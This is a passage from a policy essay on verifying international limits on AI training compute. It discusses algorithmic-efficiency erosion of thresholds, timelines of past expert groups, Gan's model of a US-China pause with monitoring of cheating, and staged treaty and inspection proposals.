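| 16 times | 2.6 × 10²⁶ | 3.9 × 10²¹ | 3 days |

At the middle rate, the limit would permit models that would have needed 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP when the study began, which is above the EU's threshold for special duties. At the highest rate, it would permit models equivalent to runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, the level at which the 2023 US executive order required a report. The compute needed may also fall in jumps. Scher and colleagues report one estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut it by a factor of 7.2 on its own.

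While an expert group worked, a limit on training compute would become harder for companies to accept. Training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If that continued, the largest training runs would use about 25 times as much compute after two years. Companies would then have to give up more to comply, even though the limit would prevent less than it would have at the start.

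### Reasons the limit might last longer

Some of this apparent progress may depend on having a lot of compute. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), the switch to the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data could account for most of the gains between 2017 and 2023. Both changes help more in larger training runs. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* illustrates this with a method that doubles efficiency at 10¹⁵ FLOP but multiplies it by 1,000 at 10²⁵ FLOP.

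A developer who had to stay below 10²⁴ FLOP might therefore gain less from new methods than the leading companies have. A limit could also slow the discovery of new methods. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a University of Chicago team reports that the most important past advances took large amounts of compute to develop and test.

This is a good reason to expect a treaty to hold up better than the table suggests once it is in force. It does little to make up for the time spent on a study, because companies can keep training at full scale until the limit applies.

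Scher and colleagues would slow the erosion by also restricting research that makes AI generally more capable or harder to monitor. They think enforcement is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. But inspectors can count chips much more easily than they can establish what a researcher is thinking about, and many scientists would oppose the rule. An expert group would mislead governments if it promised them a lasting limit on compute without mentioning research.

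### How long past groups took

The durations of earlier expert efforts suggest how much a fixed limit might weaken before a report was ready:

| Expert effort | Length | Loss at 3 times a year | Loss at 6 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva conference on test detection, 1958 | 7 weeks | 1.2-fold | 1.3-fold |
| VEREX, from mandate to report | About 2 years | 9-fold | 36-fold |
| Council of Europe's AI study | 27 months | 12-fold | 56-fold |
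| Ozone working group | 3 years | 27-fold | 216-fold |

The seismologists worked for more than 17 years before negotiations began. If the compute needed for a task fell by two-thirds every year for that long, a task that took 10²⁴ FLOP at the start would take one H100 at full speed about five seconds at the end. The trend can't continue indefinitely, but nobody knows when it will stop.

Much of the delay in past groups came from scheduling and diplomacy. The first group on fissile material met for only eight weeks, yet its report appeared three years after the General Assembly asked for it. The American consultants on atomic energy produced a complete plan in just over seven weeks of nearly full-time work. A full-time group on compute could write a useful first report within months. Practical trials would take longer, and governments would also need time to agree on a mandate and negotiate.

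Barnett argues that limits on training need to come before anyone creates a model that could cause a catastrophe or automate much of AI research, but nobody can say when that deadline will fall. Training such a model might take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few chips could run it. Nobody has a reliable way to prove that a developer has deleted every copy, because training a large model involves copying it across many machines. A treaty agreed after such a model exists would have to include monitoring of very small clusters.

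Barnett acknowledges that there may be no clear warning before this point and concludes that governments should act early. Someone who thinks such models are decades away could reasonably accept a slower study. Either way, a group can show only that it would waste less time than its predecessors, not that it would finish in time.

### How Gan models an agreement to pause

A treaty can also become harder to maintain after it takes effect. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause in AI development between two countries. Gan is an economist at Texas A&M University, and his model works like this:

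1. One country leads and the other follows six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and by picking up the leader's ideas. At the start, the leader's ideas account for 81 per cent of its progress.
2. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less to copy as it gets closer. It therefore needs 12 months to catch up instead of six.
3. Both countries agree to pause for 36 months, but they keep adding chips, and their compute doubles every six months. A follower that secretly resumed at the start would catch up in 12 months. After one year of the pause it would need only 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7. This is the time the leader has to discover the secret programme and respond.
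4. Each government values the possible outcomes differently. In arbitrary units, cooperation is worth 2.5, a secret advance that the rival never answers is worth 3.2, and an open race is worth 1. Waiting while the rival advances is worth 0.6, so a government that discovers cheating in time will restart its own programme. The cheat then gets only the value of a race.
5. Monitoring detects cheating at an average rate of *m* findings a month. Over a response time of *w* months, the chance of missing it is e^(−mw).
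6. Monitoring costs each government 27 × *m*, and neither will pay more than it gains by avoiding a race.

A government has no reason to cheat if cooperation is worth at least as much as the gamble:

2.5 ≥ 1 × (1 − e^(−mw)) + 3.2 × e^(−mw)

This simplifies to *m* × *w* ≥ ln(2.2/1.5), or about 0.383. The countries need more monitoring when they have less time to respond. But cooperation is worth only 1.5 more than a race, so the most monitoring either will accept is 1.5/27, or about 0.056 findings a month. The response time must therefore be at least 0.383/0.056, or about 6.9 months. In Gan's main example, the response time falls below that level after month 18.9, even though neither country has cheated and the gap between their models has not changed since the start.

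### What changes Gan's dates

| Change to the main example | Last month in which both would still cooperate |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same amount of safety research, and verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting after an alarm takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader but is still six months behind | Never |

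Each row changes only one thing, so the result for cheaper monitoring does not include matched safety research. From month 31.8, the model no longer applies because the 36-month pause would end before a secret programme could catch up, so that month does not mark a breakdown in cooperation.

Gan counts these months from the start of the pause, so they do not set a deadline for an expert study. They do suggest that the study should try to lower the cost of monitoring, since halving it would extend cooperation by almost 13 months. But if China closed the gap with the United States while the study was under way, an agreement might never become possible at the original monitoring cost.

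The dates themselves deserve little confidence. Gan chose the value of each outcome and the cost of monitoring as illustrations, and some of the most important numbers have no evidence behind them. When he instead uses the risks from the scenario behind his model, in which full-speed development has a 75 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, the countries can cooperate only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

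The growth of compute matters nearly as much. In Gan's example, compute doubles every six months, which is fourfold growth a year. But Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, estimated in November 2026 that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. Slower growth would give the countries more time. They could also slow growth themselves by limiting the installation of new chips, which Gan's example does not include.

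He also assumes that a country loses its strategic position once the other overtakes it during the pause. Yet in his simulation, a leader that waited out the full 36 months would still be first to build AI that surpassed human experts in every field. If only that result mattered, the follower's secret advance would not be decisive, and there would be less to deter.

Governments would probably want more assurance than the model requires. At the minimum level of monitoring, a secret advance succeeds 68 per cent of the time. Even if both sides spent as much on monitoring as they were willing to, a secret advance at the start of the pause would succeed about 51 per cent of the time (e^(−0.056 × 12)). Those odds might deter a calculating government, but they would be hard to defend before the US Senate. Gan's monitoring cost also covers only resources. It leaves out Coe and Vaynman's concern that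 inspections expose military weaknesses, which would make the bargain even harder to reach.

### Experts first or political commitment first

If experts meet first, leaders can learn what they could verify before they promise anything, and governments can take part without accepting that there should be a treaty. Both are advantages when neither the United States nor China wants limits. But the experts then have no deadline, and compute limits become less effective while the study continues.

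A political commitment gives specialists a definite task. The ozone working group knew from its first meeting that it was drafting a convention. But an early commitment can also hide a disagreement. The 1995 mandate to negotiate a treaty on fissile material left unresolved whether the treaty would cover existing stocks. A promise to "limit dangerous AI" could hide a similar dispute if the United States thought it meant future Chinese models and China thought it meant existing American ones.

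Scher and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches. They describe a staged route to their treaty, which they present as a hypothetical scenario and not a recommendation:

1. The American and Chinese leaders declare that they will not use AI for certain purposes, including a promise not to strike first with AI-driven cyberattacks on essential infrastructure. Both countries start to track chips and research verification.
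2. They exchange confidential information every year on their most important AI systems and data centres, and give notice of training runs above an agreed size.
3. They negotiate a ban on the largest runs while testing ways to verify it. Other countries begin to make commitments.
4. The full agreement takes effect.

Two later stages cover solving the safety problems and then building superintelligence.

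Under this plan, leaders commit early, but only to steps that do not require reliable inspections. Specialists work on verification from the first stage, and their results affect the negotiations while the terms are still open. This seems better than waiting for either a finished study or a promise to accept limits. The incident channel that the two governments agreed on in September 2026 fits the second stage, so they could build on it.

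The plan has no dates, however, so either government could stay for years at a stage that suits it. If the first three stages took two years each, and the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of 3 each year, that requirement would fall 729-fold over the three stages. The drafters also provide for review conferences only every three years after the treaty takes effect, although they say more frequent ones may be needed. The technical body could change the thresholds between conferences.

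Governments can reduce the harm from delay by acting while the experts work. Barnett recommends that they locate existing chips, strengthen controls on smuggling, fund monitoring technology, and encourage small buyers to rent computing power instead of owning chips. None of these steps requires a treaty. A register of chips would also give an expert group much better evidence, although a government that disliked the idea of limits might refuse to create one for that reason.

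### Who should appoint a compute group

The United States and China should appoint the group jointly, with equal numbers of members and an agreed budget. They have most of the machines, and only they can give inspectors access to them. The members should work full time and include chip engineers, people who have run large training jobs, and experienced weapons inspectors. Diplomats could attend but should not be the majority, which was a problem with the first fissile material group.

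Either government could still end the group by recalling its experts. The risk would be greatest if the group were part of the AI dialogue, because a dispute over chip exports could then stop the technical work too. A separate, fixed-term mandate would help, as it helped the seismologists continue when other test-ban talks collapsed. It would not force an unwilling government to take part, however. Other countries might also reject rules they had no part in designing. The group could invite them into later trials, but this would add delay.

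### The question it should answer

A good question for the group would be how large a training run either country could hide from the other for six months, and what it would cost to reduce that size. The group should not decide whether AI is dangerous or how much compute to allow.

The six-month figure is a choice, but it is close to the 6.9 months of response time required in Gan's example. The group's answer would be an estimate that both sides could test and revise. To produce it, the group would have to judge a complete system of checks, which VEREX never did. Governments could then decide how much hidden training they were willing to risk.

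Training may stop being the right thing to measure. Some models already give better answers when they run for longer, so a developer can increase their abilities without a larger training run. Barnett thinks this could make it necessary to monitor inference as well. The group's advice on training might then be excellent but no longer useful. The group could review every few months whether limits on training still restrained the models that governments worried about, and say so plainly if they did not.

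### Joint trials

The members should test their estimates by trying to cheat. Each country could provide an ordinary commercial data centre with older chips, where a team would hide a forbidden training job among permitted work. Inspectors from the other country would try to find it. In a second trial, a team would set up a small undeclared cluster, and investigators would look for it using satellite images, electricity records and chip sales.

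Such trials would give both governments evidence they had helped to collect. Unlike the seismologists' trials, they would include a deliberate attempt to evade detection.

But each side would learn how the other looked for violations, and neither would reveal its best methods of hiding them, so the inspectors would probably do better in the trials than against a determined government. If they could not find even a cluster that the other team was willing to let them look for, the two governments would know that they were not ready to rely on a limit of that size.

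### Limits that can change

If the group proposes a numerical limit on compute, it should also propose a method for updating it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) recommends that an expert panel meet regularly to revise the limit. The limit would be lowered when a model reached a given score on a broad set of tests with less compute than earlier models had needed. The paper cites the EU's AI Act, which lets the European Commission update thresholds without full parliamentary approval.

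Governments might reasonably refuse to sign a treaty whose main limit others could later tighten. Experts also disagree too much about the rate of progress to make the adjustment automatic, since published estimates range from no fall to a 60-fold fall each year. A compromise would be to let the panel lower the limit by a set amount each year and give each government a veto over any larger cut.

Even a perfectly adjusted limit would eventually fall within reach of clusters too small to require registration. To hold capability constant, a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to 10²² after about 4.2 years if algorithms became 3 times as efficient each year, 2.6 years at 6 times, or 1.7 years at 16 times. The 16 H100s that the MIRI draft leaves unregistered can reach 10²² FLOP in about a week. Adjustable limits would therefore give governments a few years before they had to choose between monitoring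 smaller clusters, restricting research, and accepting more capable models.

### A date for deciding on a mandate

Before the group starts, both governments should agree that their leaders will decide within 18 months whether to open negotiations. The group could publish its first estimate after six months and the results of its first trials after a year. If a fixed limit weakens by a factor of 3 each year, it would weaken by a factor of about 5 in 18 months, compared with 9 in two years. At a factor of 6 each year, those figures would be about 15 and 36. At the deadline, the leaders could open negotiations, decline, or allow one short extension for a stated purpose.

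A deadline might produce a confident answer based on poor data, as happened in 1958, so it should apply to the governments, not the research. The specialists could continue their trials whatever the leaders decided, and new results could reopen the question.

The leaders could also let the date pass. The biological weapons experts had some protection against this because a majority of the convention's parties could call a conference to consider their report. With only two sponsors, a majority would require both. If the date fell just before an American election, or during a dispute over chip exports, one government might reject a proposal that it would have considered a year later. Publishing the results would make it harder to blame a refusal on missing evidence, but it could not make either leader agree to negotiate.
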